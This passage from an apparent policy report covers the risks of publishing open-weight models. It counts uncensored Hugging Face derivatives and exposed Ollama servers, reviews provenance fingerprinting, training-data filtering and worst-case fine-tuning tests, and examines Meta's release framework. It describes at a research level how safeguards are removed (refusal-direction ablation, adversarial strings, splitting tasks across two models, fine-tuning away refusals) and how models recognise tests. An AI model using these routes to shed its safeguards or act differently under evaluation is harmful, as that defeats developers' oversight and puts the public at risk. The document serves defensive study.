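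10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts derivatives whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and also reviewed everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. They then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results.

| Type of repository | Number |
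|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Harmful training datasets | 178 |
| Search results that did not belong | 5,367 |

Based on the shares 10a Labs reported, Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the total. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of them later disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, but copies of its work remained elsewhere.

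The monthly number of new originals rose from about 89 to about 338 after November 2025, when a new tool let people remove safeguards with a single command. Meta closed Muse Spark five months later. Anyone comparing the counts before and after that closure will have to allow for the tool, which probably affected them much more than Meta's decision did.

10a Labs did not have people check GPT-5's sorting. It counted repositories, several of which may hold the same weights, and it couldn't count modified models that people kept private. The broader count by Lambert and Brand also misses many modified models because it leaves out copies repackaged for personal computers.

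An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar total by a different method. It started with 1,218 models known to be uncensored and mapped how 17,104 models and their training datasets were related. A machine-learning program then inferred which others were likely to be uncensored, and identified 11,598. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all were uncensored. This suggests that few of the identifications were wrong, but it doesn't show how many uncensored models the method missed.

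The two totals can't measure growth because the studies define an uncensored model differently. Lin and colleagues included the original Mistral 7B, which had no safeguards to remove and accounted for over 19 million downloads. They also found that 33% of the uncensored models had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms, so a count on one site understates their availability.

### Identifying the model behind a service

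A provenance test tries to identify a chatbot's base model from its behaviour. Meta could use one if it suspected that a chatbot used for fraud ran on a derivative of Llama and the operator wouldn't say. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the ability to send requests.

The tester gives both models the same T short prompts and compares the first token of each answer. Their similarity is

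μ = (number of prompts on which the first tokens match) / T

If the chatbot and Llama match on 430 of 1,000 prompts, the match rate μ is 0.43. This could be a coincidence, because unrelated models often match too. The tester therefore repeats the comparison with several unrelated control models. If the chatbot matches Llama significantly more often than it matches any of the controls, the tester classifies it as a derivative of Llama.

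On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90% to 95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true matches. In a wider search, where few services used the suspected base model, false alarms would make up a larger share of the reported matches. The tested models had at most 4 billion weights, so the results may not hold for a model the size of Muse Spark Open. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test, and warned that heavy retraining could hide a model's origin.

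Later methods deal with some of these weaknesses. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested a fingerprint against attackers who knew exactly how it worked and trained two small models to evade it. The fingerprint still worked, but the attackers did not know which 200 questions the owner would use.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to identify a model by its internal pattern when it refuses a request. The method works after ordinary fine-tuning, merging and compression, but it is least reliable after changes that break the safety training, and those derivatives are the ones a safety team most needs to trace.

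Another method, from *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), separates compressed copies from different models by only a small margin. Copies compressed to 4 bits scored between 0.82 and 0.85 for similarity to their originals, while the most similar pair of different models scored 0.81. The method also ranked candidate bases for five models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, placing the right one first once and second four times. Such rankings can help an investigation but aren't enough to support an accusation.

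### Scanning the internet for exposed servers

Security researchers can find some privately run models by scanning the internet. Ollama, a free program for running models locally, accepts requests only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, from a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The 13% of servers that appeared most often accounted for nearly 76% of the sightings, while 36% of servers appeared only once.

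Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether the researchers counted servers, sightings or days online. These names may be Ollama's labels for a model's architecture, in which case "qwen2" includes Qwen2.5 and "llama" includes some Mistral models. Even so, the ranking suggests that many people were still running models from 2024. The monthly figures cover March to December 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 that April. The scan ended before Meta closed Muse Spark, so repeating it could show whether the closure changed Llama's position.

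About 72% of the compressed formats on these servers used 4 bits per weight, the level at which Wu and colleagues' fingerprint had almost no margin. At least 201 servers had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only the instructions that servers disclosed, and their method doesn't detect whether someone has removed safeguards from the weights. The researchers could not identify the network type for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the classification, which makes it harder to find someone to contact.

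A scan shows which models a server offers but not what people ask them. It also misses every server behind a firewall, where careful operators, including hospitals and criminals, would put them. Scans can also miss servers on unusual ports (the numbered channels through which programs receive traffic). In an earlier scan that covered every port, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found over 25% of about 10,600 exposed servers on ports other than Ollama's usual one. The later figure of 175,108 includes every server that appeared at any time in 293 days, so the two counts don't show that exposure grew sixteenfold.

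### Learning from incident reports

The first sign of misuse is sometimes a victim's complaint or a journalist's investigation. Senator Blackburn could name Gemma in her complaint to Google because she knew which model had produced the false accusation. But someone who receives a scam message usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

Investigators can sometimes identify the models behind a public service. Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI applications on the web and identified 543 models behind them, of which 173 were uncensored. But this only works if the application is public and reveals enough about its model. Misuse of hosted models is easier to document because the developer has the records. Counts of published incidents will therefore tend to overstate the danger of closed models relative to open ones.

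### What changes after a closure

After Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, the company could monitor how people used it, but learned nothing more about private copies of Llama 4. Anyone Meta banned from Muse Spark could go back to Llama 4. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) reports that people at all skill levels on cybercrime forums were looking into self-hosted models, partly to avoid bans. A banned user may not need a powerful computer, since exposed Ollama servers let strangers run models at the owner's expense.

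How much banning a user from a closed model achieves depends on how much better that model is than the best open one from any developer. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that lead at less than a year. A ban hinders a user who needs help with an attack that only the newest closed models can manage, at least for some months, but it barely affects a user who writes scam messages.

Other companies can also use closed models to improve models whose weights they later publish. Anthropic reported that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, some of which have open weights, and that Claude's safeguards do not transfer through such training. Anthropic could count the more than 151 million exchanges because it hosted Claude, but it can't monitor what people do with the Qwen models on their own machines.

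Closing a model family can make misuse appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose 1,000 people misuse an open model and its developer detects none of them. The developer then releases a closed successor, 300 of the 1,000 switch to it, and the developer catches half of those. Its next threat report will describe 150 cases, up from zero, although the same 1,000 people are doing the same things. If the developer later publishes the successor's weights and the 300 move to private copies, reported cases will fall back to zero.

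### What changes after publication

A developer that hosts a model before publishing it can learn how people try to misuse it while there is still time to respond. Meta hosted Muse Spark models for about six months before releasing Muse Spark Open. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends a period of monitored public access for this reason, as one step in a staged release. Thinking Machines publishes open-weight models and sells hosted fine-tuning, which would be one of the steps in such a release.

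The evidence from a hosted period is incomplete because people are using the model with its safeguards on. If a filter blocks someone's requests, the developer learns what they wanted but not what they would have done with the answers. Other people will wait for the weights to be released, so the developer won't see their requests at all.

Hosted fine-tuning could come closer to real conditions. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer using it as a step towards publishing a model wouldn't want to restrict the training data, so people with harmful aims would have little reason to disguise their data. That seems optimistic, since a criminal would have to trust the developer not to ban them or report them to the police.

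After publication, the developer has to rely on derivative counts, provenance tests, scans and incident reports to learn about private copies. It can make provenance tests easier by building an identifying mark into the weights before release. Casper and colleagues note that marks added while a model generates text are less useful here because the user can switch them off.

### What outside researchers lose when a family closes

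Open weights let outsiders look for flaws that the developer has missed or not disclosed. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Thinking Machines lists several discoveries about refusals that researchers could make only because they had the weights.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open models to compute strings of characters that make a model answer harmful requests. Many of these strings also worked on hosted models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. Outsiders could check whether this flaw carried over by pasting the strings into a hosted model.

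Other discoveries are harder for outsiders to check on a closed model. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in the open models they studied depended on a single direction in each model's internal state, and that removing it largely stopped the model from refusing. The same is probably true of many closed models with similar training, but the direction differs from model to model, and outsiders need the weights, or equivalent access to the internal state, to find it. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Developers of closed models can test for both weaknesses, though neither study proves that their models have them.

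The more two versions have in common, the more an outsider can infer about one from the other. An attack that works on Muse Spark Open has a good chance of working on the hosted version it came from. But the open model's extra safety training could change how some attacks work, and filters on Meta's servers might block an attack that the hosted weights alone would not resist. Outsiders can infer much less about Muse Spark from research on Llama 4, because the two models have so little in common.

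Closing a model also makes some safety tools less effective. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a method by Zhong and Raghunathan that detects backdoors in derivative models but works less well without the base model's weights. If a company sells a fine-tune of a closed model, an outside auditor may have to use the weaker version of the test.

When a family closes, researchers can still study the old weights, and they can send requests to the new model if it has a public service. Some of the experiments on removing safeguards that Casper and colleagues cite used closed models that customers could fine-tune through an API. Thinking Machines proposes giving vetted safety researchers access to a model's internals before its weights become public. A developer could offer the same access to a model it never intends to publish. But it would choose the researchers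 and could end their access, whereas anyone with a copy of Llama 4 can study it without asking Meta.

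## What has to be redone before a closed model's weights are released

When a developer judges a closed model safe to release, it is usually judging the whole service, including filters, account controls and monitoring that aren't part of the weights. Before publishing the weights, it has to work out how much that judgement depended on the rest of the service.

Meta's risk rating for Muse Spark depended heavily on the model's safeguards. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as "high" without safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as "moderate or lower" and released the model in its own app. The safeguards were refusals, a system to detect and deter people who kept trying to misuse the model, and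 long-term monitoring of users.

### Which parts of the safety case lapse

A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a release is safe enough. The table shows how publishing the same weights would have affected Meta's April safety case. Muse Spark Open builds on a later version, which needed its own tests in any case.

| Part of the April safety case | After publication |
|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the weights | Present in the official copy, but anyone can train them away |
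| Refusal rates of 98.0% for hazardous biology and 99.4% for chemical agents | No longer reliable, because Meta measured the weights and filters together |
| Detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring | Absent on private machines, optional for hosting companies |
| No tests of malicious fine-tuning, because users had no access to the weights | The reason no longer holds |
| Full assessment of help with novel biological weapons left for future releases | Meta would have to do it before publishing |
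| Tests of misuse by agents treated as a baseline for future products | Relevant immediately, because anyone can connect the model to other software |
| Tests of knowledge and ability | Still useful, but people may be able to raise the scores by further training |

Agent tests are easy to overlook when deciding what to redo. In April, users of Meta's app could not connect Muse Spark to outside tools and have it carry out a harmful multi-step plan, so Meta treated its agent test results as a forecast. On AgentHarm, one of these tests, Muse Spark complied with 26.0% of harmful requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. If Meta had released the weights, users could have connected the model to a browser and an email account on the first day.

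People who know a model only through the developer's app may also expect the downloaded version to be more cautious than it is. Muse Spark without filters refused 11.0% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, while the faster mode of Meta's app refused 30.3%. Outside testers found a few ways around the safeguards before launch, and Meta fixed most of them in the app. Before publishing weights, a developer has to check which past fixes are in the weights and which are in filters that will stay on its servers.

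Before releasing the weights, the developer removes or limits dangerous knowledge, strengthens the model's behaviour, runs a worst-case fine-tuning test, compares the results with those of models that people can already download, and decides whether to go ahead. The first two steps change the model, so they have to come before the test. If the developer retrains the model after the test, it has to run the test again.

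### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

If a model never learned a subject, someone who wants its help with that subject has to teach it, not just get it to stop refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives by filtering text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data.

They first had a language model list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. About 92% of the documents in the main training set had fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. The rest could go to a small classifier, which checked whether a document was really about dangerous biology or only mentioned a word such as "pathogen". The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms, which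 removed 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the documents for the final phase.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and there the filtered models did about as well as chance.

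The researchers attacked the filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens of biological text related to threats for about 10,000 steps. The models still resisted substantially at the end, while attackers can usually undo other safeguards within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous subjects. The hospital from earlier sections could therefore fine-tune a filtered model on its notes with less risk of accidentally restoring dangerous knowledge.

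The protection failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can find the text can read it without a model. That argument is good when the attacker needs a single fact, but weaker when they need help combining a hundred papers.

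The attack also took little computing power, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and a determined group could use many times that. The experiment shows that filtering increases the computing power an attack needs, but not how large that increase can be.

In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues concluded that filtering training data gives more durable protection when developers remove data about a whole field of science or engineering. They found that it works poorly for simple tendencies such as toxicity and for narrower scientific topics. They did not know whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need more extensive filtering. This question matters a lot for releases the size of Muse Spark Open, which has more than a hundred times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

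The review also cited a 2025 finding by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggested that the details of the filter may matter, but developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to compare them. Web access may also explain the result, because Wallace and colleagues let the model browse in their biological tests, and browsing can supply much of what a filter removes.

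Filtering training data may make a model less useful to medical users. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability, but they left virology and medical genetics out of those tests because the subjects overlap with the material they had filtered out. A hospital that wants to use a filtered model to write about infections would have to test it on those subjects.

### What a developer can do after training

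Data filtering has to happen before or during training, which is a problem for a developer that built a model for closed use and later decides to publish it. Casper and colleagues noted that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. The developer could retrain the model from scratch on filtered data, at close to the original cost. It could instead use a method such as circuit breaking, but ordinary fine-tuning may undo that.

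A third possibility is to distil the closed model into a new one using only filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues cited a small trial of this by Lee and colleagues, with models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps. But the method would suit a developer that already publishes smaller versions of its closed models.

Meta said at Muse Spark's launch that it had filtered the model's pretraining data, but the April version scored 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, close to GPT-5.4's 88.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.1%. Meta may have removed more dangerous material that this test doesn't cover, but the model kept the kind of knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. If Muse Spark Open kept it too, the extra safety training is unlikely to have removed it.

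A developer that might publish a model one day should therefore filter the training data before it knows whether it will. Filtering costs little compared with a second training run, but the closed version would lose the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggested reducing that loss by giving trusted customers of the hosted version access to a separate database of sensitive material, since a filtered model can still use information in the prompt.

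### Moonshot's cut to hacking skills

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. It also trained a version without these cuts, which makes their effect unusually easy to see. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

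| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the open-weight predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one version to the next. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The released model failed 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%, but still solved well over twice as many as Kimi K3.

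Most of the improvement probably came from general training in programming. A model has to read code and find the mistake whether it is exploiting a flaw or repairing one. Casper and colleagues listed hacking among the areas where nobody yet knows how well filtering works, because the harmful and useful abilities are closely connected. Moonshot's result is a first indication that removing attack material alone has a limited effect.

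The history of Kimi K3 suggests that specialised examples matter to some extent. US officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says this may explain K3's weak hacking scores, since Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks and few such answers would have reached the training data. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's filters had already made a similar cut to K3's training data by accident.

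Moonshot's method differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so Moonshot could leave attack material out of the added training but not remove what K3 had already learned. Someone with enough computing power could also train the released model on attack material. The version whose added training included it gives a rough idea of what they might achieve with resources like Moonshot's.

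Outsiders can check only part of this. Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could verify the scores until the weights came out. Even with the weights, outsiders can't test the version without the cuts, so they have to trust Moonshot about the size of the reduction. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, scored Kimi K3 at 32% on a different test, ExploitBench. Running ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro would independently measure how much the model's hacking ability has grown since K3.

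### Strengthening behaviour in the weights

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, but the model card, which Lambert quoted, still recommends that people add guardrails suited to their own use. Lambert inferred that the training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by only about one point compared with Muse Spark 1.2.

In its announcement, Meta wrote that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It included no safety scores, but referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon. A useful report would give the refusal rates of the weights alone, before and after the extra training, and show how much fine-tuning would undo the improvement.

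Extra safety training is worthwhile even though people can remove it, because many never will. A company that puts Muse Spark Open behind a customer-service chatbot without adding a filter benefits from the refusals trained into the weights. The training protects much less against people who deliberately modify the model. CTC Sentinel (2026) described a benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails left on "abliterated" models, which people had modified to remove refusals. Casper and colleagues wrote that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

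Safety training and filtering work better together. When O'Brien and colleagues combined them, the models became more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks altering the model's internal state. The researchers also had Claude write incorrect versions of the dangerous documents and trained models on them, but this did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They suspected that the false documents had made the models better at guessing the right answers.

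Developers also have to consider whether a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. Meta found that 19.8% of Muse Spark samples from public benchmarks contained a statement that the model might be in a test, compared with 2.0% of samples from Meta's own benchmarks. Meta found limited evidence that this suspicion changed the model's behaviour, but a developer about to publish weights should still rely more on private tests than on public ones.

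### Worst-case fine-tuning tests

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, testers fine-tune the model as a capable attacker would, then measure what it can do. The mildest form trains the model to comply with every request. The resulting helpful-only variant shows what the model can already do when it doesn't refuse. Meta had a helpful-only version of Muse Spark in April and used it as an upper baseline in some tests. Meta did not then train that version towards dangerous tasks, because it assumed that users couldn't get the weights.

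Thinking Machines tested helpful-only variants of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two models it planned to publish, on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The variants provided no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company gave no scores, so readers can't tell how close the models were.

Thinking Machines also gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. The company's own tests covered text, images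 and sound, and included harmful prompts in 17 languages, paired with similar-looking harmless ones. A developer that releases the weights of a closed multimodal model needs to test this broadly, because a filter on its servers may have been catching harmful image requests that the model would not refuse on its own.

OpenAI went further with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and then tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may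 have slightly increased what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the most dangerous abilities available.

The OpenAI test is closer to what a well-funded attacker would do. Testing a helpful-only variant would show whether a model knows how to grow a virus, but not whether it could learn to do so from a few weeks of training. However, OpenAI's test requires expertise in the dangerous subject, suitable training tasks and a lot of computing power, which smaller developers may not have. It also creates a dangerous model that the developer has to protect from theft.

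A failed attack is convincing only if the attackers were competent. One check is to use the same attack on a model where it ought to succeed. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* passed such a check because it defeated safeguards that other researchers had developed, while the filtered models resisted it. A developer that reports an unsuccessful worst-case test should include this comparison and state how much data and computing power its testers used.

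### Comparing the model with those people can already download

The developer then has to estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Suppose that a new model scores x on a dangerous task after worst-case fine-tuning, and that the models people can already download score y₁, y₂ and so on after the same treatment. The difference is

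x − max(y₁, y₂, …)

A positive result means the release would give people a model that scores higher than any existing one. On Moonshot's test, without any fine-tuning, the uncut Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash by 4.8 points, while the released version scored 4.7 points below it. The cuts had a modest effect on ability but moved the model from above its open rival to below it. This might not hold in a worst-case test, since an attacker could fine-tune either model on hacking material.

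In April, Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models that it did not name. The tests covered practical obstacles to an attack, such as acquiring and producing a dangerous substance.

| Test (score out of 100) | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

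Muse Spark led the best open model by 13.4 points on chemical threats, trailed it by 6.3 on biological threats and tied with it on operations. An average over the three tests would hide the chemical lead, which matters most for the release decision. Muse Spark was tested with its safety training in place, so a version without refusals might have scored higher.

By October the comparison had become easier for Meta because other companies had published stronger models. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in general performance. That suggests a low marginal risk, although general performance is an imperfect guide to a model's ability in chemistry. A developer can therefore reduce a model's marginal risk by waiting for others to release stronger ones, without making its own model safer.

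Comparing a new model with the best existing one has a weakness when many developers do it. If each may exceed the best existing model by three points, ten successive releases can raise the available ability by 30 points, though no developer considers its own step significant. Open-weight models have already advanced quickly. According to CAISI, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking as recently as June 2026. Developers can guard against this gradual increase by also comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model on a given date or a person using only a search engine.

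### Deciding whether to publish

OpenAI cited its fine-tuning results as one reason for releasing gpt-oss. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, but its decision was relatively easy because Inkling was not among the most capable models. The company expects the balance to change as its models improve. Meta wrote that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in its own framework.

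A developer that gets a bad test result can publish a smaller or filtered model, keep the weights closed and repeat the comparison later, or offer hosted fine-tuning that it can monitor and revoke. It should decide how it would respond before it announces a release date, because a promise like Meta's for Muse Spark 1.2 makes it awkward to act on a worrying result.

Even a careful worst-case test covers only the methods its testers know about, but the published weights stay in circulation. Someone may later find a cheaper way to fine-tune the model. The single-command tool for removing safeguards worked on models published before it existed, and a future method could make dangerous skills just as easy to add. An old model may also become more useful when someone connects it to a better search engine, laboratory software or a program that coordinates many copies.

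Combinations with other models are even harder to test. In 2024 Jones and colleagues showed that people can misuse two models together even when each seems safe alone. They gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong model that refuses dangerous requests, and the harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't. A published model can be used as either of the two, and the other model may not exist yet when the developer runs its tests.

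Developers can allow for some of this by leaving a wide margin between the worst-case result and the level they consider dangerous. They can also repeat the tests on published models when new methods appear. They can't recall the weights after a bad result, but they can warn hosting companies and the people who defend against attacks, and they can make a better estimate before publishing the next version.

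## How existing release rules use capability thresholds

After a worst-case fine-tuning test produces a score, the developer needs a rule for turning that score into a release decision. A complete rule specifies the harm to prevent, the capability to measure, the test conditions, the threshold, and what the developer does when a model crosses it. It also specifies who decides and who may overrule them. "We won't publish models that help people make biological weapons" covers only the harm and the action. Two employees applying it in good faith could disagree about the same model if one tests it with its refusals in place and the other trains them away first.

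### Meta's framework of April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers most of these parts. Version 2 is dated 7 April 2026 and applies to open releases, API access and closed models, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

| Part of the rule | Meta's version |
|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophes from cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, or loss of control over an AI system |
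| Ability | Skills that a threat scenario requires, such as breaking into a large corporate network |
| Test conditions | Usually without safeguards, with tools an attacker could add, and after fine-tuning if Meta may publish the weights |
| Threshold | Whether the model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| Action | Deploy, deploy with safeguards, or limit further development |
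| Who decides | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
| Who may overrule them | Nobody by name, though the board has general oversight |

The framework covers only what Meta calls frontier models. A model counts if Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or if it is likely to be more capable in one of the three risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also counts if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. Under this last criterion, a model stays covered even if Meta publishes it after a stronger successor appears. Small models such as Muse Glimmer may never be covered.

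Meta sorts frontier models into three levels. A model at "moderate or lower" could not substantially contribute to any of the threat scenarios, and Meta may deploy it. If deployment could substantially contribute to one, the model is "high", and before deploying it Meta must add safeguards and show that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A model is "critical" if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deploying it would uniquely enable an attack and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned setting. How Meta plans to release a model can therefore change its level. If a filter on Meta's servers could contain the risk of such an attack, the model would be high as a hosted service but might be critical if Meta planned to publish its weights.

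Meta rates a model's risk before applying safeguards, then adds the safeguards required for that rating, tests whether they work, and assesses the remaining risk. This order is useful when a closed model is about to become open, because it separates what the model can do from what the surrounding service prevents. But Meta can't simply reuse the original rating, because fine-tuning may bring out more ability than Meta found in the hosted version.

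Hacking is the area where Meta gives the clearest numbers. It starts with simple puzzles, each with a single target and few defences. The model gets ten attempts at each puzzle, and one success is enough. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates its hacking risk moderate or lower. For a model that succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

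1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If every puzzle is equally hard, a model reaches the 75% threshold once p, its chance of success on one attempt, is about 0.13. It can therefore fail six out of seven attempts and still reach the threshold. Suppose a hosted model has p = 0.10 and scores 65%, which gives it a rating of moderate or lower. If fine-tuning raises p to 0.15, the score rises to 80%. Meta would then have to treat the open release as high-risk and withhold it until Meta had run harder tests.

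Those harder tests leave more room for judgement. Meta's standard for a high rating is "reliable and consistent success" on realistic challenges, but its example is a model that completes one attack on a corporate-scale network, within ten attempts, without setting off an alarm. A model that succeeded only once in ten attempts would meet the example, though few people would call it reliable.

For chemical and biological weapons, Meta compares the model's ability with that of human experts where it can, rather than setting a comparable score. Its illustrative standard for safeguards requires the model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of requests that could support the development of biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Those thresholds make some sense for a hosted model, since monitoring may catch a person who keeps trying.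 For open weights, Meta also promises to consider attackers who can train the model further. Such attackers can remove refusals, so refusals alone could hardly reduce a high-risk open model to moderate risk. Taken literally, the framework leaves Meta little room to publish such a model unless it lacks the dangerous knowledge.

A model can also distort a test's results if it recognises that it is being tested. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had previously examined. Meta found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of those three concerned dangerous abilities or launch decisions. The framework commits Meta to taking such behaviour into account but does not specify how much to adjust a score.

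The weakest part of the rule is how deployments are approved. One passage allows either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk to approve a deployment, but another requires the chief AI officer's approval. That officer, Wang, also leads the laboratory that builds the Muse models. Employees who believe Meta has broken the framework can report it anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation, but their reports go to an internal governance team and to the same two officials.

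When a model moves from closed to open release, the framework requires Meta to "promptly" update its preparedness report, which explains the risk ratings and the deployment decision. The update can come after the weights are online. Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report for Muse Spark Open when it released the weights. If outsiders found an error in a late report, Meta could act on it for a hosted model, but with open weights it could only correct the next release.

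### Changes to Meta's rules since 2025

Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025. Meta called it a first iteration and expected to revise it. The change log in version 2 lists different actions for each level.

| Risk level | Action in 2025 | Action in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

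Meta also changed the main standard for the upper levels from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute". This makes the framework stricter in one respect, because a model can contribute to an attack without being indispensable to it. More models should therefore receive a high rating, but the framework now explicitly permits Meta to deploy such models once the safeguards work.

Meta replaced its "do not release" rule on 7 April 2026 and released Muse Spark the next day, after failing to rule out that the model posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. The old rule might not have blocked the model, because the 2025 framework used a different standard and let Meta reduce a model's risk from high to moderate with safeguards. But Meta's release rules don't constrain it much if it can revise them the day before a launch.

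Version 2 made it clearer who is responsible by naming two officials, whereas the 2025 framework left approval to an unnamed leadership team. By October Meta was using another document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and wrote that Muse Spark Open had met its thresholds for release. The announcement gave neither the thresholds nor the name of the person who approved the release, so it doesn't show whether the two officials kept their role.

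The October decisions are also hard to reconcile with the April ratings. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk for Muse Wonder without safeguards, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. Muse Spark received the same rating in April. Meta kept Wonder closed, but three days later it published a descendant of Spark.

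There may be a good explanation. Muse Spark Open may have scored lower than Meta feared in worst-case biology tests, or the new framework may give more weight to what other open models can already do. Meta may also have found safeguards that survive fine-tuning, though that would be surprising and worth publishing on its own. A pre-safeguard rating in the full evaluation report would help outsiders choose between these explanations.

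### Fixed thresholds and marginal risk

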